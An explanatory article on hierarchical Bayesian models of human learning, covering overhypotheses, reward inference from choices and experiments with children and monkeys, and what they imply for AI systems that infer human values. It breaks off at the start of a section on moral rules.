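# What hierarchical Bayesian models of human learning imply for inferring human values

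## Background: values, behaviour and Bayesian inference

A hierarchical Bayesian model is a statistical model that estimates particular facts and, at the same time, the general pattern those facts come from. Cognitive scientists use these models to explain how people, including young children, learn a great deal from a few examples. Since about 2000, AI researchers have worked on the similar problem of how a machine could estimate what a person cares about from their actions or their choices between two options. Together, these lines of work raise the question of whether a system that infers human values should start with general knowledge of how values are organised, and whether it should learn that knowledge from data.

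The question matters because behaviour reveals only a few of a person's values. Someone may make several hundred choices in a working day without showing what they think about cruelty to animals or helping a brother in debt. An assistant that manages their money or answers their letters will eventually face a decision that depends on such values, and it will have to act on an estimate of them.

Even when a value is at stake, it predicts behaviour only weakly. In *Why Are General Moral Values Poor Predictors of Concrete Moral Behavior*, van den Berg, Kroesen and Chorus (2022) looked at earlier studies that compared people's general moral values, measured by questionnaire, with specific acts. The significant correlations did not exceed 0.2 to 0.3, so values accounted for at most 4 to 9% of the variation in behaviour. In their own three studies of self-reported behaviour, such as following COVID-19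 rules and volunteering, general values were also poor predictors, though values worded for the particular context did somewhat better. *The Relation Between Human Values and Perceived Situation Characteristics in Everyday Life* describes the link between values and directly observed behaviour as weak or even absent.

Part of the explanation is that several steps separate a value from an act. The person must notice that the value bears on the situation, judge which action it favours, form the intention and carry it out, and circumstances can interfere at each step. Van den Berg and colleagues imagine a civil servant who ranks fairness above loyalty and so refuses to issue a friend a permit without due procedure. If the friend and a stranger were drowning and the civil servant could save only one, the civil servant would still be expected to save the friend. An observer who saw only the rescue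 would wrongly infer that the civil servant ranks loyalty above fairness.

### Values, preferences and reward functions

Here, a value is something a person cares about that guides many choices, such as fairness or the welfare of kin. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz, whose theory of ten basic values is a standard one in the field, describes values in *Understanding values* (2022) as desirable goals that hold across situations. Honesty and obedience, for example, can matter at work, in sport, in politics and among friends or strangers (European Social Survey, *ESS core questionnaire human values*, 2023). Attitudes and norms, by contrast, usually concern a specific action or object. Schwartz also holds that each person ranks values by importance, and that action follows from the trade-off among the values relevant to the situation.

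A preference is one person's ranking of particular options, such as fruit over cake or one answer over another. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, call preference a "thin" concept because it leaves out why one option is better than another. In their account, people construct preferences from values and reasons by evaluating the options against each value separately, then weighing those evaluations against one another as far as they can before deciding. The reasons behind a preference matter when the options change. Suppose two people both choose fruit over cake, one to keep her weight down and the other because he is vegan and the cake contains eggs. Their preferences agree now but will differ when a vegan cake is offered.

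A reward function assigns a number to each outcome or action, and modellers use it to represent what an agent wants. The utility of a course of action is the sum of its rewards, so for a single choice, reward and utility are the same. Reward functions are compact and easy to compute with, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that a function scoring each moment separately cannot easily express the wish to keep a promise, unless the description of each moment includes the promise. A single scale also forces a ranking of options that a person may not rank, such as staying poor in a democracy and moving to a country that offers material security without political freedom.

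The three notions can be kept separate mathematically. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives each value its own function, which scores how far an outcome promotes or demotes that value and so produces a separate ranking of outcomes. An agent's value system combines these scores according to the importance the agent attaches to each value. The combined score can serve as a reward function, but the separate scores and their weights cannot be determined from the totals alone.

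Most work on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in line with human intentions and values, has not carefully distinguished values from preferences. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 papers on value alignment from 2016 to 2024 and judged that 79% neither defined nor described values, while 82% treated preferences as a stand-in for them. Both figures should be treated with caution. The sample consists of papers that cite four well-known works, most of them about learning from human feedback, so it was bound to lean towards preferences, and the annotators agreed only about 75% of the time on whether a paper defined value. Still, a separate survey, *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), also found that authors use the terms values, goals and preferences interchangeably. *What Do People Actually Want From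 AI?* (2026) describes a practical result. For InstructGPT, an early model that followed instructions, OpenAI asked annotators to consider whether answers were helpful, honest and harmless, then collapsed their feedback into one signal, which doesn't distinguish a deep moral commitment from a mild taste in wording.

### Bayes' rule and the choice rule

Bayes' rule states how far an observation should change one's confidence in a hypothesis. Write h for a hypothesis and d for the data:

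P(h | d) = P(d | h) × P(h) / [sum of the same product over all the hypotheses]

P(h) is the prior, the probability of the hypothesis before seeing the data, and P(h | d) is the posterior, its probability afterwards. P(d | h), the likelihood, is the probability of the data if the hypothesis were true. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of grey clouds on a summer day. Sunshine is the most common weather but seldom comes with grey clouds. A forest fire would explain them as well as rain would, but fires are rare. Rain has the highest posterior because its prior and likelihood are both reasonably high.

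To apply the rule to values, let each hypothesis be a reward function and let the data be what the person chose. The likelihood then needs a choice rule, an assumed link from utilities to choices. The usual one is the softmax rule, which alignment researchers also call Boltzmann rationality:

P(choose a) = exp(β × U(a)) / [sum of exp(β × U) over all the options]

Here U(a) is the utility of option a, and β sets how reliably the person picks the better option. The person chooses at random when β = 0, and the probability that they choose the best option approaches 1 as β grows without limit.

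The softmax formula has more than one interpretation. It can describe somebody who makes mistakes, but fewer of them when more is at stake. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set out the economists' interpretation, in which the person makes no mistakes. Each option has some extra appeal that the person can see and the observer cannot. If this hidden appeal follows a Gumbel distribution, which is roughly bell-shaped, a perfectly consistent person's choices look to the observer exactly like softmax choices. The "noise" may therefore be the chooser's error or the observer's ignorance.

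With only two options, the softmax rule reduces to

P(choose a over b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (U(a) − U(b))))

and with β set to 1 this is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 for paired comparisons. It is also the formula that developers use to train reward models, the learned functions that score an AI system's outputs. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people pairs of video clips, one or two seconds long, of a simulated robot or an Atari game, and asked which was better. They then fitted a neural network so that the difference in total reward between two clips predicted the winner. They compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap in points between two players gives the chance that one beats the other.

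A small example shows the machinery at work. Someone picks fruit over cake. One hypothesis puts the utility of fruit 2 points above that of cake, the other puts it 2 points below, and the two have equal priors of 0.5. With β = 1, the first hypothesis gives the choice a probability of 1 / (1 + exp(−2)), or 0.88, and the second gives it 0.12. Bayes' rule yields

0.5 × 0.88 / (0.5 × 0.88 + 0.5 × 0.12) = 0.88

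so one piece of fruit moves the first hypothesis from 0.50 to 0.88. A second such choice would take it to 0.98.

That confidence depends less on the choice of fruit than it seems, because it also depends on assumptions the observer made before the person chose. If the prior for the first hypothesis had been 0.1, the same choice would have raised its probability only to 0.45. With the original prior but a β of 0.5, which describes a more erratic chooser, the probability would be 0.73. Christiano and colleagues allowed a 10% chance that a person answers at random, reasoning that people make mistakes at a steady rate however obvious the answer is. Adding that allowance to the original prior and β gives 0.84.

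### Learning rewards, and what the data can settle

Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring a reward function from observed behaviour. It reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a programmer supplies the reward and the machine finds behaviour that earns a lot of it. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced the problem, assuming optimal behaviour, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* in 2000. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps, where a model with 360 million parameters learned from 110 million trips how travellers trade off factors such as traffic, distance and scenery.

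Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a system using people's judgments of its outputs. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the standard form, in which developers first train a language model to imitate good answers, then fit a reward model to people's choices between pairs of answers. Finally, they adjust the language model to score highly on the reward model, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point.

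A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data of a given kind would determine it. In the fruit example, utilities of 3 and 1 give the same choice probabilities as utilities of 103 and 101, so no number of choices between fruit and cake can distinguish them. Liu and colleagues note that pairwise choices can identify only differences in reward.

Some of this ambiguity is harmless. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) observes that a system that only needs to find the best course of action can use any reward function with the same best course as the true one. But ambiguity can matter when circumstances change, because Rawat and Rust show that two reward functions that fit behaviour equally well in one environment can predict different behaviour in another. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*,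 Skalse and Abate (2024) explain the ambiguity informally by saying that people can have several reasons for doing the same thing. They add that the assumed link between what people want and what they do is always somewhat wrong. This raises the problem of the planner, which is whatever turns a person's reward function into behaviour, including biases and mistakes.

### A level above the prior

The prior of 0.5 in the fruit example was simply stipulated. In a hierarchical Bayesian model the prior has unknown parameters of its own, and the model learns them from the same data as everything else. Write u for the person's utilities in particular cases and θ for the unknown parameters above them:

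P(u, θ | d) is proportional to P(d | u) × P(u | θ) × P(θ)

The first factor is the choice rule. The second is the old prior, which now depends on θ, and the third is a prior on θ itself. Psychologists use the term "overhypothesis" for a general belief at this upper level about what kinds of particular hypotheses are likely.

Suppose θ records whether a person is health-minded, with a prior probability of 0.50 that they are. In any pair of foods, the healthier one has the 2-point advantage with probability 0.9 if the person is health-minded and 0.1 if not; otherwise the less healthy one has it. After the person chooses fruit over cake, the probability that they prefer fruit is still 0.88. But the choice also raises the probability that they are health-minded from 0.50 to 0.80, which changes what we infer about foods nobody has watched them choose. The probability that they like salad better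 than chips rises from 0.50 to 0.74. Without the upper level, and with a separate prior for each pair of foods, it would stay at 0.50 however often they chose the fruit.

The gain depends entirely on how closely the particular cases follow the general value, and the figures of 0.9 and 0.1 are generous. They imply a correlation of about 0.6 between being health-minded and any one choice, at least twice what van den Berg and colleagues found for moral values. With 0.7 and 0.3 instead, the correlation falls to 0.3, the top of the range they report. One choice of fruit then raises the probability of choosing salad only to 0.56. Ten healthy choices from ten different pairs would make it all but certain that the person is health-minded, but the probability of choosing salad still could not exceed 0.70, because that is the probability for someone known to be health-minded. The comparison is rough,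 since moral questionnaires differ from food choices, but it gives an idea of how much an abstract value can help a system predict a person's choices.

A model can learn how tight the link between values and behaviour is instead of assuming it. The chapter *Hierarchical models* in the online tutorial Probabilistic Models of Cognition adds a second unknown at the upper level, a number for how strongly each new case should conform to the general pattern, and the model learns that number too. With this addition, a value that predicts little about behaviour would get little influence.

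The upper level of a hierarchical model could hold abstract values, but it could instead hold a group norm, the average weighting of values among similar people, or statistical regularities that nobody has named. One argument for values is that, as Schwartz observed, they apply across situations, which should help a model predict choices in unfamiliar cases. The vegan at the cake stand also supports using values, since his next choice makes sense only to someone who knows his reason. However, values correlate only weakly with behaviour, and a wrong guess at the upper level affects everything below it. If the person took the fruit because the cake was stale, a flat model would be wrong only about cake, while a hierarchical model would also change its predictions about salad.

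## How a learner acquires abstract knowledge and particulars together

A learner can discover how closely particular cases follow a general pattern. The standard illustration comes from the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who coined the word "overhypothesis". Someone empties several bags of marbles from a stack and finds that some hold only black marbles and others only white. They then draw one black marble from another bag from the stack. One marble is normally poor evidence about a whole bag, but here it seems reasonable to conclude that the rest are black too, because the earlier bags support the overhypothesis that each bag in the stack holds marbles of one colour.

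### The marble model

Kemp, Perfors and Tenenbaum (2007), in *Learning overhypotheses with hierarchical Bayesian models*, turned Goodman's puzzle into a model with three levels above the data. The lowest holds the colour mix of each bag, such as 60% black and 40% white. The middle level describes the stack with two parameters: β, the average mix across all the bags, and α, which controls how closely individual bags keep to that average. (This β has nothing to do with the β in the choice rule.) The top level is a fixed prior on α and β. Reading "~" as "has the distribution", the whole model is:

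α ~ Exponential, with mean 1

β ~ Uniform over all possible average mixes

mix of bag i ~ Dirichlet(α × β)

marbles from bag i ~ random draws from the mix of bag i

A Dirichlet distribution assigns probabilities to mixes, which are sets of proportions that add up to one. When α is small, most of the probability lies on mixes that are nearly all one colour. When α is large, most of it lies near β, so every bag resembles the stack as a whole.

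For given values of α and β, the prediction about the next marble follows a simple formula. If n marbles from a bag have included k black ones, and β is the average share of black, then

P(next marble is black) = (α × β + k) / (α + n)

In effect, the learner adds α imaginary marbles, in the stack's average proportions, to the n real ones. Suppose there are two colours, β is one half, and the learner draws one black marble from a new bag. If α is 0.1, the next marble is black with probability (0.05 + 1) / 1.1, or 0.955. If α is 10, the probability is (5 + 1) / 11, or 0.545, which is barely above the 0.5 it was before the first draw. The learner can therefore infer much more about a bag from one marble when α is small.

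The learner can infer which case applies from earlier bags. For simplicity, suppose α is either 0.1 or 10, with equal prior probabilities, and the learner draws two marbles from each bag. By the formula, the second marble matches the first with probability 0.955 if α is 0.1 and 0.545 if α is 10. Each matching pair multiplies the odds that α is 0.1 by 0.955 / 0.545, or 1.75. Ten matching pairs multiply the odds by about 270, which raises the probability that α is 0.1 from 0.5 to 0.996. One mixed pair would divide the odds by ten, because its probability is only 0.045 if α is 0.1 and 0.455 if α is 10.

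A learner who has seen no other bags and draws one black marble from a new bag predicts that the next marble from it will be black with probability 0.75, the average of 0.955 and 0.545. That probability rises to 0.953 if the learner has already seen ten matching pairs from other bags.

The full model allows any positive value of α and learns β at the same time. Kemp and colleagues gave it ten all-white bags and ten all-black ones. After a single black marble from a new bag, it predicted that 99% of that bag would be black. A comparison model, with α and β fixed at their prior averages, predicted 75%, as it would have whatever the earlier bags contained. The researchers then gave the hierarchical model bags that were each 10% to 40% black. It inferred a high α and an average of about 25% black, and after one black marble from a new bag, it still predicted that the bag was mostly white.

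The comparison model is an ordinary Bayesian model with a fixed prior. Critics of such models object that a modeller can choose the prior to fit almost any pattern of data. Kemp, Perfors and Tenenbaum (2006), in *Learning Overhypotheses*, reply that learning an overhypothesis amounts to learning a prior, so the modeller need not choose it. In the later paper they concede that an ordinary model could make the same predictions given the right joint prior over all the bags. That prior would be very complicated, because it would have to specify how the contents of each bag bear on those of every other bag. The hierarchy's practical advantage is that its extra level produces this prior from two simple distributions, leaving the modeller much less to specify.

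Marbles may differ in material as well as colour. The model gives each feature its own α and β, so it can learn that bags are uniform in colour but not in material. The overhypothesis also extends to colours the learner has never seen, if the modeller has included them as possibilities. A learner who draws one green marble from a new bag can then infer that the rest are probably green. A learner who had concluded only that every bag is either all black or all white would have no basis for predicting the rest of the bag.

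### Discovering how many kinds there are

A single α for each feature is too crude when there are different kinds of categories. Cups share a shape but may be made of china or tin, whereas sand is always the same material and takes any shape. A model with one α for shape would fit an intermediate value that suits neither cups nor sand.

Kemp and colleagues therefore let the model sort categories into kinds, each with its own α and β, without fixing the number of kinds in advance. The prior over possible sortings is the Chinese restaurant process, named after diners who tend to join busy tables. Once the model has sorted N categories, the next one joins an existing kind with m members with probability m / (N + γ), and starts a new kind with probability γ / (N + γ). The researchers set γ to 0.5, so if five categories already form a kind of three and a kind of two, the sixth joins the larger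 kind with probability 0.55 and the smaller with probability 0.36, and starts a third with probability 0.09. Statisticians call such a prior nonparametric because it lets the number of parameters grow with the data.

The prior favours a small number of kinds, but a few clear examples can outweigh it. In one simulation, the model received two examples from each of four categories. Two categories contained solid things that matched in shape but differed in material, and the other two contained non-solid things that matched in material but differed in shape. From these eight examples, the model correctly inferred two kinds. Given a new solid thing, it predicted that others in the same category would share its shape, and given a new non-solid thing, that they would share its material. Because β represented one kind as typically solid, the model could use a new thing's solidity to assign it to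 a kind, and α then determined which of its features to generalise.

A learner could use the same prior to sort people into groups with different norms, without a predefined list. The groups would be those that best fitted the data, and they might not match any that their members would recognise.

### From colours to causes

Causal knowledge is a richer kind of abstract knowledge than a colour mix. It is also closer to the problem of values, because an observer is interested in values partly as causes of what people do.

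In *Theory-Based Causal Induction*, Griffiths and Tenenbaum (2009) place a causal theory at the upper level. The theory generates possible causal models of a particular system, and each model generates data. The theory specifies what types of thing exist, which causal relations among them are plausible, and what form those relations take, for example whether a cause always produces its effect. One application is the "blicket detector", a machine that psychologists use in experiments with children. It lights up and makes a noise when certain blocks, called blickets, touch it, but blickets look no different from other blocks. In the simplest theory of the machine, only blickets set it off, and they always do.

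With that theory, a learner can identify a blicket in two trials. Suppose a third of all blocks are blickets. Blocks A and B together set off the machine, which raises the probability that B is a blicket from 0.33 to 0.60. When A alone then fails to set it off, B must be a blicket. If the theory were that blickets work only half the time, the same two trials would raise the probability for B to just 0.73. Griffiths and Tenenbaum use this reasoning to explain why one flip of a switch convinces us that it controls the light, while one response from one participant does not convince a psychologist of anything. We expect switches to be reliable and participants to vary. They also warn that someone with the wrong theory may reach false conclusions even after extensive experience.

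The learner is given the blicket theory in advance. Kemp, Goodman and Tenenbaum (2010), in *Learning to Learn Causal Models*, built a model that learns much of the upper level. Their running example is about which of nine drugs give headaches to which of six people, a total of 54 separate causal relations. The model looks for a causal schema, which sorts people and drugs into categories and specifies how each category of drug affects each category of person. With two categories of people and three of drugs, six general statements cover all 54 relations, though only approximately, because drugs in the same category may differ somewhat in strength.

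Another of their examples, offered only as an illustration, is closer to inferring people's values. In a schema for a summer camp, counsellors are popular or unpopular, children are polite or rebellious, and orders are fair or unfair. Polite children accept a fair order from a popular counsellor, but may get angry at an unfair order or at any order from an unpopular counsellor. Someone who had learned this schema could predict how a child would react to an order the child had never received.

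The schema determines how much a learner can infer from a single observation. In the simulations, the model learned about identical-looking blocks, some of which activated a machine. In one case, each earlier block had worked either never or about half the time. When a new block worked once, the model expected it to work about half the time in future. In another case, each earlier block had worked either about 10% or about 90% of the time, and after one success the model expected the new block to work about 90% of the time.

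A learner also has to notice when something is unlike anything it has met before. If no earlier block had ever worked, one success led the model to split its probability between two explanations: the new block was like the others and the success was a fluke, or it belonged to a new category of strong activators. Further successes led the model to infer a new category, but more slowly when the earlier blocks had occasionally worked, because a fluke was then more plausible. Two simpler models failed here. One ignored all earlier blocks, so its predictions were the same whatever the training. The other assumed that every new block was a copy of an old one, so it could never infer that this block was different. Inferring values requires a similar balance, since most people resemble others in some respects but an occasional person does not fit any known group.

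Goodman, Ullman and Tenenbaum (2010), in *Learning a Theory of Causality*, moved to a more abstract level and asked whether a learner could discover the general principles of causation. These principles concern interventions, or changes from outside a system, such as a person flipping a switch. In the standard theory, nothing within the system causes an intervention, and each intervention directly affects only one variable. The researchers wrote eleven candidate laws in a logical language, including false ones such as "every pair of variables is directly related". Combinations of up to five laws yielded 691 usable theories, all equally probable at the start. The learner observed 50 systems of four variables each. It had to find the correct theory and identify which of 543 possible causal structures each system had.

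### The blessing of abstraction

In most runs, the learner found the correct theory with fewer than 30 observations per system, before it had worked out most of the individual systems. By about 60 observations per system, it did as well on those systems as a learner that had the correct theory from the start. Goodman and colleagues call this the "blessing of abstraction", a play on the "curse of dimensionality", which is the rapid growth in the number of hypotheses as a problem gains dimensions.

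The effect arises because all 50 systems provide evidence about the theory, whereas evidence about one system's structure comes mainly from that system. *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (Ambuehl, Bhui and Thysen, 2026) describes this as a larger effective sample at the abstract level. Similarly, someone who draws two marbles from each of 32 bags has only two marbles by which to judge any one bag, but 32 pairs by which to judge α. The effect was not due to a smaller choice of theories, since the learner had more theories than causal structures to consider, or to a prior that favoured the right theory. It is surprising if one assumes that people master particular cases before they generalise.

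How much a learner gains at the abstract level depends on how the evidence is spread. Kemp and colleagues divided 64 marbles among different numbers of one-colour bags. With one marble from each of 64 bags, the model learned nothing about α, because no bag had two marbles to compare. With 32 marbles from each of two bags, it became confident about those two bags but much less so about bags in general, so it learned the particulars first. It learned most about α from two marbles in each of 32 bags. With β fixed at one half, the 32 matching pairs favour an α of 0.1 over an α of 1 by about 2,200 to 1, while the two large bags favour it by only 17 to 1. Goodman and colleagues found the same pattern for causal theories. Learning was very slow with only five systems, however many observations the learner made of each, and fastest with many systems and a few observations of each.

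For values, this suggests that a few choices from each of many people would reveal more about how values are organised than long records from a few people, provided there are at least two related choices per person. A long record would still be better for inferring the values of the person who made those choices.

To learn quickly, the learner also needs some observable sign of the abstract structure. Goodman and colleagues gave the learner observable features that marked some variables as interventions. An infant's sense of having done something itself might play the same role. Learning was quick even when the features identified only half of the interventions, but extremely slow without any features.

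The simulation's conditions were also favourable. The true theory had generated all the data and was among the 691 candidates, and the learner could check every one. Goodman and colleagues had not yet explored how noise in the evidence interacts with its variety. This gap matters for inferring values because an observer sees them only through choices, which may include mistakes.

The marble model gives a rough idea of how noise affects learning. Suppose the learner misreads the colour of one marble in five, and knows it. Each matching pair now favours an α of 0.1 over an α of 10 by a factor of 1.29 instead of 1.75, so ten matching pairs give odds of about 12 to 1 instead of 270 to 1. The learner can make up the loss with more bags. But if the learner is unaware of the misreadings and the true α is 0.1, only 66% of the pairs will appear to match, and the learner will put α at about 2, a value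 at which every mix from all white to all black is equally likely. With only two marbles per bag, more bags will just make the learner more certain of this wrong answer. Pooling evidence from many cases therefore corrects for random error, but not for a false assumption about how the errors arise.

### What must still be built in

Adding levels reduces what a modeller has to assume, but some assumptions are always needed. Kemp (2008), in *The acquisition of inductive constraints*, cites the "no free lunch" theorem that no learning method beats random guessing when averaged over all conceivable situations. A method therefore succeeds only if its assumptions suit the problem.

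The marble model starts with a prior on α and β and rules for how each level generates the one below. It is also given the bag each marble came from and colour as a feature to track. Kemp and colleagues report that changing the mean of the prior on α hardly affected the pattern of results. They hope that the top level of any hierarchy will likewise need only a prior so simple that nobody would object to it, but they leave open whether the approach can always achieve this.

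Richer models need more built in. The model of drugs and headaches starts with the assumptions that there are people and drugs, that taking a drug might cause a headache, and that it should look for categories. It learns which categories there are, but its developers acknowledge that it cannot explain how a learner comes to think in terms of causal powers. Goodman and colleagues give their model a logical language for stating theories, a general ability to learn, and the features that mark interventions. They call this position "minimal nativism" because the learner begins with powerful general machinery and some crude detectors but no theory of causation.

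A system that infers values would need comparable starting points. Its designers would have to decide what counts as the same choice on two occasions, what kinds of things the upper level can contain, and how utilities produce behaviour (the choice rule). The choice rule corresponds to the assumption that marbles are drawn at random from a bag, but it is much less secure, because we can empty a bag to check its contents but cannot inspect a person's utilities directly.

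## What experiments show about abstract learning in children and adults

The models described so far show what an ideal learner could infer from a few bags of marbles. Psychologists have tested whether people draw the same inferences. Their results could mean that people merely behave as if they learn overhypotheses and particulars together, that the mind carries out something like the models' computation, or that the beliefs people reach in this way tend to be true. Most of the experiments test only behaviour, but the truth of the beliefs matters most for building a system to infer values, because human learning is worth copying only if it leads to accurate beliefs.

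### Infants and toddlers

By the age of three, children who hear a name for an unfamiliar object extend it to other objects of the same shape, even if the colour and material differ. This "shape bias" is an overhypothesis about names, and it lets a child who has seen one whisk recognise others. Smith, Jones and colleagues tested whether experience can produce the bias by training children who were too young to have it (*Object Name Learning Provides On-the-Job Training for Attention*, 2002).

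Eight of the sixteen 17-month-olds received the training. Once a week for seven weeks, they played with objects that the experimenter called by four invented names, such as "wif" and "zup". Each name went with two objects that had the same shape but differed in size, colour and texture. In the eighth week, the experimenter held up one of these objects, named it, and asked the child to pick another from three new objects, one matching it in shape, one in colour and one in texture. Trained children chose the shape match 88% of the time and untrained children 36%. Guessing would give 33%. A week later, the experimenter repeated the test with new names and new objects, and trained children chose the shape match 70% of the time, compared with 34% for untrained children.

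The training also seemed to speed up learning at home. Parents reported that over eight weeks, the trained children learned an average of 41 object names and the untrained children 14. The two groups did not differ in how many other words they learned.

Parents who brought a child in for training might have started naming more things at home, so a second experiment, with 24 children, gave three groups similar visits. The first group received the original training and extended new names by shape 65% of the time. The second learned names for two categories that shared a colour and two that shared a texture, so no one feature mattered throughout, and chose by shape only 34% of the time. The third played with the same-shaped pairs without hearing them named, and chose by shape 32% of the time. These children had noticed the shapes, because they used shape to extend a name when they finally heard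 one for a familiar object, but they lacked evidence that names go with shapes. Only the first group showed the faster growth in vocabulary. Eight children per group is very few, but the main result appeared in both experiments.

Dewar and Xu (2010) report in *Induction, Overhypothesis, and the Origin of Abstract Knowledge* that infants can form an overhypothesis before they can speak. They measured how long infants looked at objects, because infants tend to look longer at something they did not expect. In the first experiment, 48 nine-month-olds watched an experimenter with closed eyes take four objects from each of three boxes. The objects from any one box had the same shape but different colours. The experimenter then took an object of a new shape from a fourth box, followed by a second object of either the same shape or a different one. For half of the infants, both objects came from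 the fourth box. These infants looked for an average of 14.3 seconds when the shapes differed and 11.3 seconds when they matched.

The other infants saw the same final displays, but the odd object came from the first box, where that shape belonged. They looked about equally long at both outcomes, so a preference for mismatched pairs cannot explain the result. The researchers tested 40 more infants with the roles of colour and shape swapped and found much the same pattern.

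Another 24 infants saw objects taken only from the last box. With no earlier boxes to learn from, they did not look longer at a mismatch in shape, and if anything they looked longer at a match. In the equivalent check for colour, infants who had not seen the earlier boxes showed no preference, but their behaviour did not differ significantly from that of infants who had. The evidence that infants learned an overhypothesis is therefore stronger for shape than for colour.

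### Categories and causes

Adults can acquire an overhypothesis within minutes. In *Learning to learn categories* (Perfors and Tenenbaum, 2009), 18 people each completed 30 short tasks with made-up symbols. Four of each item's eight features tended to go with its category, and the other four varied at random. In half of the tasks, the computer had already drawn boxes around the items that belonged together, while in the other half participants sorted the items themselves. They then judged which of two new items belonged with an item they had seen, and answered the same question about an item whose feature values were all new. Only an overhypothesis about which features matter could help with the second question.

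People did about equally well on both kinds of question, as the hierarchical model had predicted. This fits the blessing of abstraction, though 18 participants are too few to show that the two kinds are equally easy.

People's performance fell much more than the model's when they had to sort the items themselves. Participants came close to the correct categories in about two thirds of the sorting tasks, and in those tasks they answered well. Most of the drop came from tasks in which they sorted badly. This difficulty matters for inferring values because observers have to sort behaviour by motive themselves. For example, they must decide whether a colleague's late nights at work belong with her donations, as signs of duty, or with her new car, as signs of ambition.

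People also bring overhypotheses from outside the laboratory, including some about groups of people. Kemp and colleagues describe a 1983 task in which Richard Nisbett and others asked people to imagine exploring a Pacific island and meeting one member of the "Barratos" tribe, who is brown-skinned and obese. Participants concluded that most Barratos were brown, but estimated that a much smaller share were obese. Many explained that members of a tribe resemble one another in colour but not in weight. Similarly, to infer a group's norm about some value from one member, an observer needs a belief about how much members vary in that value.

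Causal learning experiments can test what happens when new evidence conflicts with an established overhypothesis. In *When children are better (or at least more open-minded) learners than adults*, Lucas, Bridgers and colleagues (2014) used a blicket detector that could follow either a "disjunctive" rule, where a single blicket sets off the machine, or a "conjunctive" rule, where it takes two blickets together. Participants first saw blocks that revealed which rule applied, and then saw new blocks tested in a way that left the rule open.

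In the second experiment that compared children with adults, a new block, D, failed to set off the machine three times on its own, and E failed once. D and F together set it off twice, and all three together did so once. If one blicket is enough, F must be responsible, and D is not a blicket. If the machine needs two, D would fail on its own even if it were a blicket, and D and F are probably both blickets.

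The researchers tested 74 children, mostly aged four and five, and 82 undergraduates. Among the children, 92% called D a blicket after conjunctive training, compared with 32% after disjunctive training and 42% with no training. Among the adults, 25% did so after conjunctive training and 11% after disjunctive training, a difference that could easily be chance. Because adults might have understood the word "blicket" differently, the researchers also asked which blocks would turn the machine on. After conjunctive training, 21 of 25 children chose more than one block, while 18 of 28 adults chose only one. No child chose more than one after disjunctive training.

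A hierarchical model can explain this if adults start with a stronger belief that one cause is enough. As an invented example, suppose a child thinks the disjunctive rule is 4 times as probable as the conjunctive one, an adult thinks it is 100 times as probable, and the training favours the conjunctive rule by 20 to 1. After training, the child gives the conjunctive rule a probability of 0.83 and the adult gives it 0.17, though both have updated correctly. Adults would do better with most real machines, as Lucas and colleagues point out, but they are slower to recognise an unusual one. A system with a prior learned from millions of people could likewise be slow to recognise that someone's values are organised in an unusual way.

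Adults are sometimes more flexible. Ambuehl and colleagues review experiments that accompanied the model of causal schemas. Participants used what they had learned about earlier objects to interpret sparse evidence about a new one. They also revised how they grouped the objects when new observations repeatedly contradicted their groupings.

### Children and other primates

The most direct test of the marble model compared children with capuchin monkeys. In *Evidence for abstract representations in children but not capuchin monkeys*, Felsche, Stevens and colleagues (2022) gave 80 children aged four and five and 11 monkeys a choice in which the better option depended on the overhypothesis. The children could win strips of stickers, and the monkeys could win food. The strips varied in length and showed either animals, which the children wanted for a picture of a zoo, or plain shapes, which they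 valued less.

The experimenter took four items from each of three containers. In one condition, the items in each container were the same type but varied in size, and in the other they were the same size but varied in type. The experimenter then drew a small item of a prized type from one new container and a large item of a less valued type from another. She drew a second item from each, hid them in her fists, and let the participant choose one. Participants who had learned that containers hold one type should choose the container that had produced the prized item, while those who had learned that containers hold one size should choose the one that had produced the large item.

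Children chose the container with the prized item 71% of the time when each container held one type of item, and 45% of the time when each held one size. Monkeys chose it 52% and 51% of the time. The earlier containers influenced the children, since their choices differed between conditions even though the new containers looked the same in both. But 45% is not reliably below the 50% expected from guessing, so there was no clear sign that children used the rule about size. After the last trial, about half of the children in the type condition could say what was in the chosen fist, but only one child in the size condition could. Children may find types easier to learn about, or may expect things to be sorted by type.

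The monkeys' failure is harder to interpret because seven of the eleven nearly always picked the same side, and the task required them to sit through a long demonstration. In *How can I find what I want?*, Felsche, Völter and colleagues (2024) therefore let participants search the containers themselves. A searcher who finds a poor item should leave that container sooner if each container usually holds one type of item than if it holds a mixture. Three- to five-year-olds were sensitive to this pattern, chimpanzees were less so, and the evidence for capuchins was inconclusive.

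Learners do not always do better when they gather their own evidence. The same article describes experiments by Zi Sim and Fei Xu in which toddlers aged 17 to 20 months had to learn whether colour or shape determined which block would activate a machine. The toddlers learned this when an adult helped to produce the evidence but not in free play, which suggests that a learner can be capable of forming an overhypothesis and still fail to collect the data needed to form it.

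### Learning the scope of moral rules

Experiments on moral rules are more relevant to human values than experiments with shapes and blocks. Suppose a child sees her brother scolded for putting a toy on the stairs. The rule might forbid only putting toys there, or it might also forbid walking past a toy that someone else left. Philosophers and psychologists call the narrower rule act-based, because it concerns what a person does, and the wider one consequence-based, because it also covers allowing the outcome.

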